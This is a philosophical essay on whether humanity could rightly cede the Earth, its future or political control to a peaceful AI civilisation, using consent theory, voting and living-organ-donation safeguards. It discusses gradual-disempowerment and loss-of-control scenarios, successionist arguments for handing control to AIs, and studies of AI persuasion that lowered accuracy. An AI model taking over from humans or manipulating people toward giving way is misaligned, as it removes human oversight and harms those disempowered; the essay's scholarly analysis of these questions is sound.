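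In *What We Together Ought to Do*, Dietz (2016) argues that any set of people who could make a sincere agreement and keep it can have reasons as a group, even if they have never acted together. He imagines two industrialists who each hold a stock of a chemical that could reverse global warming. Releasing both stocks would save millions of people, but releasing only one would do far more damage than the warming. An industrialist who knows that the other will refuse should therefore refuse too. Yet it seems obvious that the pair ought to release the chemical, and Dietz concludes that the pair has a reason to do so that neither need have alone. He thinks groups also have reasons to benefit themselves. If so, a group might have something like a prerogative to keep what it has, and might go beyond its duty by giving it up.

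Giving way could resemble the industrialists' choice. Suppose the AI civilisation can use a continent only if no humans remain there. If half the inhabitants accept death, the AIs gain little, and the other half lose many of their doctors and electricians. Dietz holds that a person has a reason to do her part in what a group ought to do only if the others will do theirs. So nobody on this continent would have such a reason to go first.

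Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, suggests that unorganised groups can have obligations too, perhaps even the people of the world at large. In one of his examples, the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards cannot safely conspire, and none can kill him alone. No single guard is therefore obliged to strike first, but each ought to be ready to join in if the others will. Since that readiness would make success likely, Aas thinks the guards as a group ought to kill Caligula. A guard who isn't ready fails in his own duty, but the group is still obliged to act.

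This reasoning does not apply to gifts. We can include the reluctant guard in the group's obligation because he ought to be less reluctant. But if giving way is beyond duty, a woman who would rather stay has done nothing wrong, and nobody may include her in the gift against her will. So humanity might have an obligation its members never agreed to, but it could not give everything away without their agreement.

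### If everybody said yes

Unanimous consent would resolve this difficulty. Each person would give up only what was her own, and there would be no dissenters to wrong. People could avoid the trouble on the continent by signing a pledge that took effect only once everyone had signed.

Ethicists disagree about whether a voluntary extinction of this kind would be wrong. Finneron-Burns thinks it would not be wrong if the principle allowing it did no involuntary harm to the interests of living people, because nobody could then reasonably reject that principle. Narveson, who wanted to make existing people happy rather than create more happy people, also saw no duty to keep the species going. James Lenman argued in "On Becoming Extinct" (2002) that humanity must end at some time, and that from a timeless, impersonal point of view it is hard to see why later would be better than sooner. He thought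 our reasons to resist an early end come from our own generation's concerns. A generation that had lost those concerns, or had decided to set them aside, would presumably have less reason to resist.

On the other side, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit thought that a catastrophe killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 per cent, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and have a long future.

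The philosopher Émile Torres explains disagreements like these by separating going extinct from being extinct. Going extinct is a process that may involve violence, grief and early death, and being extinct is the condition that follows. Torres thinks all the badness lies in the process, so extinction would not be bad if everybody freely stopped having children and nobody suffered as a result. Sidgwick and Parfit believed that the condition is terrible in itself, however gently it came about.

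Sidgwick objected to the loss of future happiness, but in the peaceful-AI case the AI civilisation would go on being happy, and would be happier with more land. A utilitarian who accepts the evidence about its welfare therefore loses his main reason for calling the universal refusal a crime, and may even recommend it. People loyal to humanity would still have reason to mourn the outcome, even if nobody had done wrong in bringing it about.

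Children are a more practical obstacle. Even if every adult were willing, humanity as a whole could not accept death now, because about 2.4 billion people are under 18 and cannot validly consent to die. If all the adults accepted death together, the children would also have nobody to look after them.

Having no children fits unanimous consent much better. The adults could stop having children at once and leave the existing children to decide for themselves when they grew up. Eighteen years later the youngest would be adults, with perhaps 25 years to change their minds. If they all still chose to have no children, and the AIs that benefited already existed, this would be the best candidate for a supererogatory act by all of humanity, because people would have acted together and on purpose, each giving up something she was entitled to keep.

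Everyone could also agree to cede control, provided that each new generation could take its own share back.

### How many people would refuse

If 99.9 per cent of 8 billion people agreed to give way, 8 million would not, which is about the population of New York City. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of everyone else, about eight people would probably refuse. The chance that nobody would refuse is roughly one in 3,000.

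Support for extinction is far below these levels, even among the people who build AI. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary hostile to successionism, cites Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because "AI will be morally superior ..." and would make the universe better. He thinks about another 5 per cent accept it because AI will be fitter to survive and almost all species die out eventually. Only the first reason has much to do with sacrifice. Someone who gives the second is resigned to losing, and on Heyd's definition resignation cannot make an act supererogatory.

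The commentary cites no survey for these figures. Critch made a similar estimate in an earlier essay, Critch (2024), *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He wrote that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, seem to feel okay about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. This is good evidence that such people exist, but weak evidence of how many there are. Critch has worked on extinction risk for years, so the colleagues who discuss it with him may hold stronger views than the rest, and people say things in conversation that they would not put in writing under their own name. The top of his range is also ten times the bottom. Even if all 15 per cent in the later estimates are sincere,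 the other 85 per cent of the profession most sympathetic to the idea have not accepted it.

In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published experiments on how about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States judged human extinction. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of humanity, and one that killed everybody. Most thought extinction the worst outcome and wanted to prevent it. But unlike Parfit, most saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and the partial one than between the partial one and extinction. They seem to have been thinking mainly about the deaths. When the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, more participants judged it uniquely bad for everybody to be affected.

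That last result should worry anyone who expects most people to consent to childlessness because it is painless. With no deaths to think about, people paid more attention to the end of the species. But participants were judging disasters, and were not told that a happy AI civilisation would replace humanity. The researchers also found that far more people thought extinction uniquely bad if it would prevent a utopian future. Successionists could take some comfort from this, since they promise a utopia, although not a human one.

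People are more willing to cede control. In November 2025, Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* found that 41 per cent of likely American voters aged 18 to 39 supported transferring power from most human lawmakers to an advanced AI that would control most public policy, while 49 per cent were opposed. The Christian Post gives the sample as 1,496 people, with a margin of error of 3 points, and reports that 36 per cent would also let an AI control the rights of individuals and families, including speech, worship and property. These voters may have been expressing disgust with politicians. They were choosing who should govern them, and presumably expected to go on living and having children.

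Other surveys suggest more caution. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 68 per cent of Americans use AI for personal purposes, but that people were more open to AI helping with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them alone. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, two-thirds of American adults thought such systems were likely to significantly harm humanity without proper safeguards.

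People who expect AI to cause human extinction may be resigned to it without consenting to it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. The answers show that most voters ranked other issues higher, which is weaker than the title's claim that they don't care. A man who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has not agreed to die by ranking the price of food above it. He has to buy food this week and may not know what he could do about AI.

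### If a majority voted for it

A cricket club may vote to give its minibus to a hospice, and the members who wanted to keep it must accept the result. They accepted that possibility when they joined, and they can leave. The monks who voted to close their monastery could bind a reluctant brother for the same reason, since he could move to another house. People who voted to keep the Earth would have nowhere else to go, so that reason would not apply to them.

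The club also has no power to give away a member's kidney, however large the majority. A vote to accept death or to stop having children would likewise dispose of what belongs to each person. If 8 million people voted against it, the other 7.992 billion would be giving their own lives and taking 8 million more. This would be wrong even with a single dissenter. In Thomson's terms, the majority would be making someone else pay for their good deed.

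The majority's willingness could not make the dissenters' deaths a gift. Medieval Catholics believed that the saints had earned more merit than they needed for their own salvation, and that the surplus went into a spiritual treasury that the pope could use to help ordinary sinners. According to the encyclopedia, few modern theorists of supererogation think merit can pass from one person to another. If a woman's neighbours outvote and sterilise her, she only suffers a loss and has no share in their generosity.

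A majority has more authority over who governs. A referendum can take a country into a union whose courts may overrule its own, and people who voted against joining still have to obey those courts. So a majority might permissibly hand much of public administration to the AI civilisation, provided that the minority kept their basic rights and a later majority could reverse the decision. This would be an ordinary political choice. Some voters might make it out of generosity, but the power they handed over would also belong to people who did not feel generous, so the transfer as a whole would be permissible but not a gift. If nobody could ever reverse it, the vote would be wrong, because it would take away from dissenters, and from everyone born later, the power over who governs that had justified it.

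A majority may similarly decide not to go to war against AI successors, as a country sometimes surrenders to spare its cities, and dissenters cannot insist that their neighbours fight. But the majority cannot forbid a dissenter from defending her own life.

Successionists who rely on majorities should also expect to lose the vote. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians at AI companies might then be tempted to release AIs capable of taking control anyway, because they think the limits would sacrifice an enormous amount of future well-being. Anyone who thinks that 60 per cent of voters could commit the rest to giving way to AIs must accept that 60 per cent could also forbid them to release such AIs. The vote to keep humans in charge would have a much stronger claim to be binding, because it would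 kill nobody, and people who wanted to give up their own lives or have no children could still do so.

### If governments decided

A government that gave away humanity's place would be in a weaker position than a majority, since it might not have asked anyone. The minister who signed the treaty would give up no more than any other citizen, and the rest of the gift would belong to other people. The case is like that of Weinberg's bricklayer, except that the minister would be taking the bricklayer's life or his children instead of his taxes.

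Most of us think a rich country may send grain to a poor one, even though some taxpayers object. A government might similarly give the AI civilisation an unused stretch of public desert. Because each taxpayer loses little and can still vote the government out, the gift seems at least permissible, and perhaps generous if the voters had asked for it. It could not be heroic of the officials, who lose hardly anything.

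Ceding control is different because officials hold their power for a limited purpose. Locke argued that a legislature may not transfer its lawmaking power to others, because the people only delegated it. If he is right, parliaments could not cede control to AI successors without asking their voters, and that vote would have the same limits as any other. One country's parliament also could not act for another country's citizens, so each country would have to decide for itself.

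Some successionists reply that the AIs would decide better. AI Frontiers cites the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. Even if he is right, better judgment alone would not entitle the AIs to control. It would be a reason for governments to ask them for advice and for voters to consider trusting them.

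A government could support giving way without exceeding its authority by leaving adults free to have no children, or to give their property to AIs, and by protecting those who would rather not. The citizens themselves would then be making the sacrifices.

### If nobody decided

Humanity could also disappear without any collective decision. In his 2024 essay, Critch estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that humans will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He gave a further 35 per cent chance that they will lose control of one of the first very powerful systems.

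In the gradual version Critch describes, some industries, such as mining, construction and freight, are enough to build and maintain machines, while others, such as farming, health care and education, serve only people. Once AI can do all the work, the first group can grow without human workers or customers, and the second can shrink. Critch expects somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent of humans to tolerate this willingly and to gain power as it continues, until they die too. Some would be greedy or short-sighted, some would hate humanity, and others would be in love with an AI companion or regard AI systems as humanity's children.

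The probabilities are Critch's own forecast. He had founded a health-care company in the hope of strengthening the human industries, so he had thought hard about the problem but also had a stake in it. Even if his numbers are far too high, the mechanism is worth taking seriously because it doesn't need unanimous consent, which a single refusal would prevent. In his scenario, a few per cent of people could be enough if they owned the right companies.

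He calls the process "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans". For everyone else it is not a sacrifice. A farmer who sells his farm because data centres have driven up electricity prices has made a business decision, or has had no real choice, but he has not offered anyone his grandchildren's future. Dissenters would find it harder each year to buy food, without ever facing a vote or an army.

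Humanity could gradually die out through separate choices that are each within people's rights. South Korea's fertility rate in 2024 was about 0.75 children per woman. If the whole world had that rate, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the last. AI successors might then inherit the Earth from people who had never thought about them. Those people's choices would be permissible, but by Benn's standard they would not go beyond duty.

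Owners and officials would be doing wrong if they could see where the process was leading and let the food supply run down because they did not mind. People who merely looked away might be doing wrong too. Aas discusses a towing company where each employee is too lazy to check whether the others would work if he or she did. He thinks it ridiculous that they could excuse one another by all being indifferent. Universal apathy would not make the loss of the Earth a gift, and it would not excuse people either. If they ought to protect one another from starvation, each of them ought at least to be ready to act when enough others are.

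### What the willing could still offer

Suppose that 8 million people refuse to give way and everyone else is willing. The willing could still offer their own shares of what humanity holds, which make up 99.9 per cent of the total. Similarly, if ten siblings inherit a farm and one objects to giving it away, the other nine can't give away the whole farm, but they can give away their own shares.

An equal share of the Earth's land for 8 million people would be about 150,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Bangladesh, where more than 170 million people live. The 8 million would have plenty of room, and there would be enough of them to keep a civilisation going. Iceland sustains its own language and literature with about 400,000 people.

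Those who refused would also keep the right to have children. If their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, there would be 8 billion of them again in about 700 years, a short time for successors who hoped to use the Earth for 100,000 years. It would be wrong to sterilise them to prevent this. But the willing could fairly insist that the land they had given away not be taken back. The refusers' descendants would then have to live on their own share, as the children of any landowner do, and could decide for themselves how many children to have there.

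The refusers would be scattered across the world, however, in places such as Lagos and Lima, and someone who wants to stay on Earth usually wants to stay in her own house. Volunteers could offer to buy the house or swap it for a better one nearer other people, but they could not force her to move to a reservation to make the gift simpler.

They would also owe her some care in how they left. If the only surgeon in a region and everyone who understood the power station accepted death in the same month, their neighbours would soon be in danger. The surgeon's life is her own, but she could reasonably be expected to train a successor first. Things that nobody can divide, such as the atmosphere and the oceans, would have to remain fit for the people who stayed, so the willing could not let the AI civilisation do whatever it wanted with them.

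Control can be divided as well. Those willing to give way could choose to be governed by the AI civilisation, while those who refused continued to govern themselves. In Shulman and Bostrom's division, humans keep 0.01 per cent of all resources, and AI Frontiers comments that "humans get to live in a terrarium". That description would be fair if the AIs decided what happened inside, but not if the people there made their own laws and owned land that the AI civilisation had no right to take back.

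A gift made only by the willing could go beyond duty, because everyone who bore the loss would have chosen to. It would also give the AI civilisation almost as much as the departure of all humanity would, unless the successors could use the land only after the last human had gone. In that case, the willing could not promise the land, because the last human might be someone who had refused to go, and if the willing died anyway, they would be giving their lives for nothing.

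## Keeping the choice free

The 8 million people who refused to give way would live among billions who had agreed to. Their neighbours might accept their right to stay and still think less of them for staying. Disapproval can make a sacrifice hard to refuse even when nobody uses force.

### How people come to expect a sacrifice

Britain fought the first year and a half of the First World War with volunteers. In August 1914 a retired admiral, Charles Fitzgerald, recruited women in Folkestone to hand white feathers, a sign of cowardice, to young men out of uniform. Until conscription began in 1916, a man could legally stay at home, but he risked being shamed for it in front of his neighbours.

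Praise can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a town puts up a plaque naming couples who had no children for the sake of the AI civilisation. A couple who push a pram past it every morning will feel compared with the people it names. Heyd's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later work by Horgan and Timmons, who distinguish what we expect of people from what we require. They think nobody has a duty to say thank you for a present, but we can blame someone who doesn't. Heyd denies that this applies to heroism, because nobody could expect Urmson's soldier to jump on the grenade. If that is right, the couple with the pram deserve no blame, however many of their neighbours have volunteered.

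Some successionists already blame people who want to stay. Shiller sees "something selfish" in the fear that people may be unable to control machines cleverer than themselves. He compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of our own sex or race, and says we need only "the grace to step out of the way". Page made much the same accusation when he called Musk a "specieist". Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Lanier has heard a harsher version from AI researchers, who think that people who favour humans over AI have caught a "reprehensible mind virus".

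The charge of selfishness is weak, since we don't call a woman selfish for keeping both her kidneys, and many people who fear AI fear for their children. People can at least answer the charge of prejudice, as Williams did. But someone who regards a refusal as the symptom of a virus has stopped listening to the reasons for it, and people can choose freely only if others will accept a refusal.

Successionists can reply that stating a moral argument is not coercion, and Shiller himself rules out force. Charities argue that people spend too much on themselves, and vegetarians argue that eating meat is wrong. If such arguments made a choice unfree, nobody could freely decide to do better after hearing one.

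Kiener (2020), in *Consent and Living Organ Donation*, supports this reply well. He imagines James, who is terrified of surgery but agrees to give part of his lung to his sick daughter because he believes he ought to. Kiener thinks James consents voluntarily. His fear does not make the decision any less his own, and overcoming it shows self-control. Someone who gave way with a heavy heart because Shiller had convinced her would also be choosing freely.

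Kiener adds that James's consent would still be voluntary even if he were wrong about his duty. Surgeons must correct a patient's medical mistakes, but they need not correct his moral ones because they have no special knowledge of ethics. AI successors could hardly use this excuse if, as some successionists believe, they will understand morality better than we do. If they knew that giving way was optional and a volunteer told them it was her duty, they ought to correct her before accepting her offer.

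The reply also doesn't cover everything people do to change one another's minds. In another of Kiener's cases, James's wife threatens to divorce him and dismiss him from the family firm unless he donates. An AI company that promoted only childless employees would be doing something similar. Giving someone a white feather is neither a threat of that kind nor an argument.

### Wrong to refuse, but not to blame

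A gentler successionist might say that staying is wrong but that nobody should blame people for it. In *Forced Supererogation* (2015), Shlomo Cohen describes a category of acts that would suit this view. They arise when a situation leaves a person only two options, one especially praiseworthy and one wrong. The situation forces her, even if nobody else puts pressure on her. In his main example, your brother will die without a lung transplant, you are the only match, and donating would make your life considerably worse. Cohen thinks you would deserve special praise for donating. He thinks refusing would be wrong because the patient is your brother, but nobody could blame you because your brother has no right to your lung.

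Cohen also argues that philosophers need this category to complete their classification of acts. Gregory Mellema had already argued that people can be blamed for omitting some acts even though omitting them is not wrong, which left one combination without a category.

| | Is it wrong to refuse? | Does refusing deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Yes | Yes |
| Cohen's forced supererogation | Yes | No |
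| Mellema's category | No | Yes |
| Supererogation | No | No |

Archer (2014), in *Forcing Cohen to Abandon Forced Supererogation*, replies with a dilemma. If being a brother gives you a moral duty to donate, donating does not go beyond duty. If it doesn't, Cohen has not shown that refusing is wrong. Cohen could object that people don't usually earn special praise for doing their duty, and usually deserve blame for neglecting it. But we praise a firefighter who runs into a burning building, even though that is her job, and Archer thinks the brother may have another unusual duty. He also points out that the table leaves out praise. Once we add it, duty has to go in more than one box, because some duties earn praise and others do not, so it may as well go in Cohen's box too.

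Archer is willing to accept Cohen's verdict on the brother and disputes only the new category. If Archer is right, the gentler successionist has no middle position, because saying that staying is wrong means saying that people have a duty to leave. Forgiving people for neglecting that duty does not prove that they have it. Cohen's case for a duty depends on a close relationship and an approaching death. Moravec and Sutton speak of machines as our children, which might supply the relationship, but the peaceful AI civilisation is not dying.

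### How surgeons protect reluctant donors

Hospitals that take organs from living donors have long experience of keeping a sacrifice voluntary. The donor is healthy, cannot get the organ back, and often has a family hoping she will agree.

Surveys differ widely on how many donors feel pressured. In Valapour's *Assessing elements of informed consent among living donors* (2011), 40 per cent reported some pressure. *Decision making around living and deceased donor kidney transplantation* reports that 10 per cent of donors felt pressure from relatives and 25 per cent from doctors, one of whom said that the patient would die without a kidney. Helfer, Stanton and colleagues, in *Assessing Pressure to Donate*, found that most potential donors felt no pressure, but that those related to the patient felt almost twice as much as those who were not. Surveys of donors probably understate the problem,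 because they leave out people who felt pressured but did not donate.

It is also unclear how many donors start the process themselves. Among about 1,200 German donors in *Health status of living kidney donors and attitude toward donation*, 92 per cent said the idea had been their own. In *Medical and non-medical factors that affect voluntary living-related kidney donation*, only 28 per cent of donors had come forward without being asked.

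Min, Koo and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers to the donation of living kidneys for kidney transplantation*, found that 113 of the 1,658 people who offered a kidney at a Seoul hospital between 2010 and 2017, or about 7 per cent, withdrew their consent. Most withdrew at the stage when they saw a psychiatrist and a transplant coordinator explained what donation involved, which suggests that a careful conversation makes a difference. American figures are harder to find. Iskander, Kulkarni and Thiessen (2018), in *Opting out and Offers of 'Alibis' for Potential Living Kidney Donors*, interviewed staff at 38 large transplant centres and found that none systematically counted the people who opted out. At 42 per cent of the centres, staff named pressure from the family or the patient as a common reason for opting out.

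In Britain, an independent assessor must interview each donor, ask about pressure and make sure she knows she can withdraw (Human Tissue Authority, 2022). American hospitals must provide an independent advocate, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* requires them to tell donors that they may opt out at any time. *A Retrospective Analysis of National Kidney Registry Integration at a Single Center* describes a centre that treats a donor's continued silence as a refusal, sends one last letter and then stops contacting her.

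Donors also get time to think, though mostly because the tests are slow. In the German registry, 88 per cent decided within three months, but the preparations took more than six months for 71 per cent. Nearly half thought the preparations took too long, and only three people thought they were too short.

A woman who does not want to give her sister a kidney may be unable to say so at home, so some hospitals protect her by telling the family that she is unsuitable as a donor. Iskander and colleagues found that 74 per cent of centres sometimes or always offered such an excuse. Eighteen per cent gave excuses that could include false or exaggerated medical information. In *Opting Out* (2013), Thiessen, Kim and colleagues prefer a vague statement that avoids lying. None of the seven people interviewed for a later study, also called *Opting out* (2017), had used an excuse. They had dropped out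 for various reasons, mainly lost wages, and several had felt alone while deciding.

### Which protections would work for millions

Half a million independent assessors, each seeing four people a day for 200 days a year, could interview all 8 billion people in 20 years. Keeping the assessors independent would be harder than reaching everyone. An assessor from the AI civilisation would gain from each volunteer, and a human assessor who had already decided to leave might want others to leave too.

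Some forms of giving way are easier to withdraw from than others. Someone who has offered to die can change her mind until the last moment, as a donor can until the anaesthetic. If volunteers for death withdrew only as often as the Seoul donors, the right to withdraw would save 68,000 lives for every million volunteers. A woman who has chosen not to have children can change her mind only while she is fertile. People who cede control can withdraw only if they keep some means of taking it back, and people who choose not to resist may change their minds too late.

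A hospital's excuse is believable because doctors turn down so many willing donors. In Seoul more than half of those who offered a kidney did not give one, mostly for reasons other than second thoughts. If every healthy adult could give way, a refusal would be much easier to recognise. One remedy would be to turn down a third of willing volunteers at random. Then, if 7 per cent of volunteers had lost their nerve, a neighbour who assumed that someone turned down was one of them would have less than a one-in-five chance of being right. Random rejection would also send home many sincere volunteers, but they could apply again.

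Secrecy would protect a man who was afraid to die, but not a couple who wanted a baby, because they could not hide the baby. They would have to rely on more considerate neighbours and on laws against dismissing or evicting people for having children. If ceding control were put to a vote, a secret ballot would protect those who voted against it.

### Whether the successors may ask

A request can put pressure on people even when they are free to refuse. *Development of an intervention to improve access to living-donor kidney transplantation* reports what patients and staff thought of sending a letter that invited a patient's relatives to consider donating. One member of the transplant staff called it coercive and "a step too far", and another worried that people would have to explain why they would not donate. Most participants saw little risk, since anyone could ignore the letter.

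People would find it harder to ignore a request from the AI civilisation if it also ran their power stations. It could still announce that it would make good use of more land, much as a museum announces that it accepts bequests, but it should not ask any particular person to give up their life. It should also answer volunteers' questions truthfully, including about how little difference one volunteer makes.

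Those who accept a sacrifice from someone else have responsibilities too. Kiener compares two surgeons whose patient, James, is under the same pressure from his family in each case. The first surgeon meets the family, explains the alternatives and does everything else he can to help. If James still asks for the operation, Kiener thinks this surgeon may go ahead. The second surgeon could tell the family that James is unsuitable, as hospital policy allows, but declines. Kiener thinks he may not operate, because he has helped to keep James trapped. Whether someone may act on another person's consent therefore depends on their own behaviour as well as on the pressure from others.

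This is persuasive about the second surgeon, but it seems odd to call James's consent voluntary in the first case, where he donates only to keep his wife and his job. Perhaps he consents under duress and the surgeon may operate anyway, because James would be worse off if the surgeon refused. Either way, the AI civilisation could not excuse itself by saying it had threatened nobody. If humans were shaming one another into leaving, and the AI civilisation could easily stop this by declining their land for a few years, it ought to decline.

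An AI successor might well decline the sacrifice in any case. In the Seoul study, 53 seriously ill patients refused a kidney that someone had offered them, and about 28 of them were parents who would not take one from a son or daughter. AI successors who cared about Clara as those parents cared about their children would not accept her life merely to be a little better off. They could accept land without such qualms if its owner had died of old age.

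### When the adviser is an AI

People thinking about giving way would probably discuss it with an AI, and two large studies published in December 2025 show that conversations with AI can change people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The most persuasive set-up moved ratings by about 16 points on average compared with a control group, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Among the participants who were surveyed again a month later, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained.

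Training a model to persuade increased how persuasive it was by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it how to argue did so by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The models persuaded people mainly by giving many facts and figures, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a model that supported one of the leading candidates. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

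Neither study asked participants to give anything up. Persuading people to give up their lives is presumably harder than changing their views on transport policy, and the small American effect suggests that firm opinions are harder to move. But a small average shift can matter a great deal when billions of people are deciding. Suppose, for illustration, that adults' willingness to accept death follows a bell curve with an average of 30 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that anyone above 70 volunteers.

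| Average shift after talking to an AI | Adults who volunteer |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| 4 points | 3.6% |
| 16 points | 11.5% |

Among the world's 5.6 billion adults, a shift of only 4 points would produce more than 70 million extra volunteers.

Some of them might have chosen well, since a person who changes her mind because an AI has told her something true and relevant is better informed, as valid consent requires. She is worse informed if the AI persuades her with false figures, and Hackenburg and colleagues give reason to fear this when developers train a model to persuade. American rules keep a donor's advocate separate from the patient's medical team. By the same principle, volunteers should not rely on advice from AIs that would gain from their departure, or from AIs built by companies that favour it. They should also spend some months away from any AI that has argued for leaving.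 Since more than half of the persuasive effect wore off within a month, a volunteer who still wanted to go after those months would give better evidence of her own wishes.

### Promises to give way

A volunteer might try to protect her decision from later doubts by making a promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this raises a puzzle. If you promise to drive a friend to the airport in the middle of the night, the drive becomes your duty, though without the promise it would have gone beyond your duty. Jason Kawall asked how the same drive could be both required and beyond duty. Benn considers someone who promises to do something beyond his duty without saying what. She argues that he cannot keep his promise, because any act that would keep it becomes his duty and so no longer goes beyond it.

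Heyd thinks the puzzle may be an illusion. The friend didn't have to make the promise, so making it was already generous. Such a drive is still something friends don't generally owe one another, although this friend now owes it. That seems right for a lift to the airport, where the driver loses a night's sleep.

Heyd's account is less plausible for Clara, if she promised the AI civilisation at 25 that she would die at 40. It implies that she was generous at 25 and would owe her death at 40, even if she had come to dread it. A hospital will let a woman who has signed every form to give her sister a kidney go home on the morning of the operation, and her sister has no claim to the kidney. Clara's promise should bind her no more than those forms bind the donor. It might oblige her to warn the AI civilisation early that she had changed her mind, or to pay for anything it had built because it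 was counting on her share of energy. A court could, however, reasonably enforce a promise to leave the AI civilisation her house.

People might also promise one another not to have children. A couple might keep such a pledge because their neighbours had signed it too, then see the neighbours have a baby when they themselves were too old to have one. They would have a real grievance, but it would not entitle them to a say in the neighbours' family. The fairest pledge would state at the start that anyone may leave it, so that nobody gave up having a child because they were relying on someone else's promise.

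Nobody can make a promise for people who are not yet born. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison in 1789 that the Earth belongs to the living, and worked out from mortality tables that laws and public debts should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, who may fairly be asked to share the cost. His point would matter if, for example, the AI civilisation had cured cancer in return for a promise that humans would leave the Earth in 150 years. People born later would benefit from the cure and might owe something for it, such as land or work.

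Descendants of people who pledged to give way to AI would not owe their lives or their chance to have children, because their great-grandparents had no right to pledge these for them. Parents may give away their own fields and leave their children a smaller farm. The AI civilisation could keep those fields, but if it also wanted the children to leave, it would have to wait until they grew up, ask them, and accept their answer.
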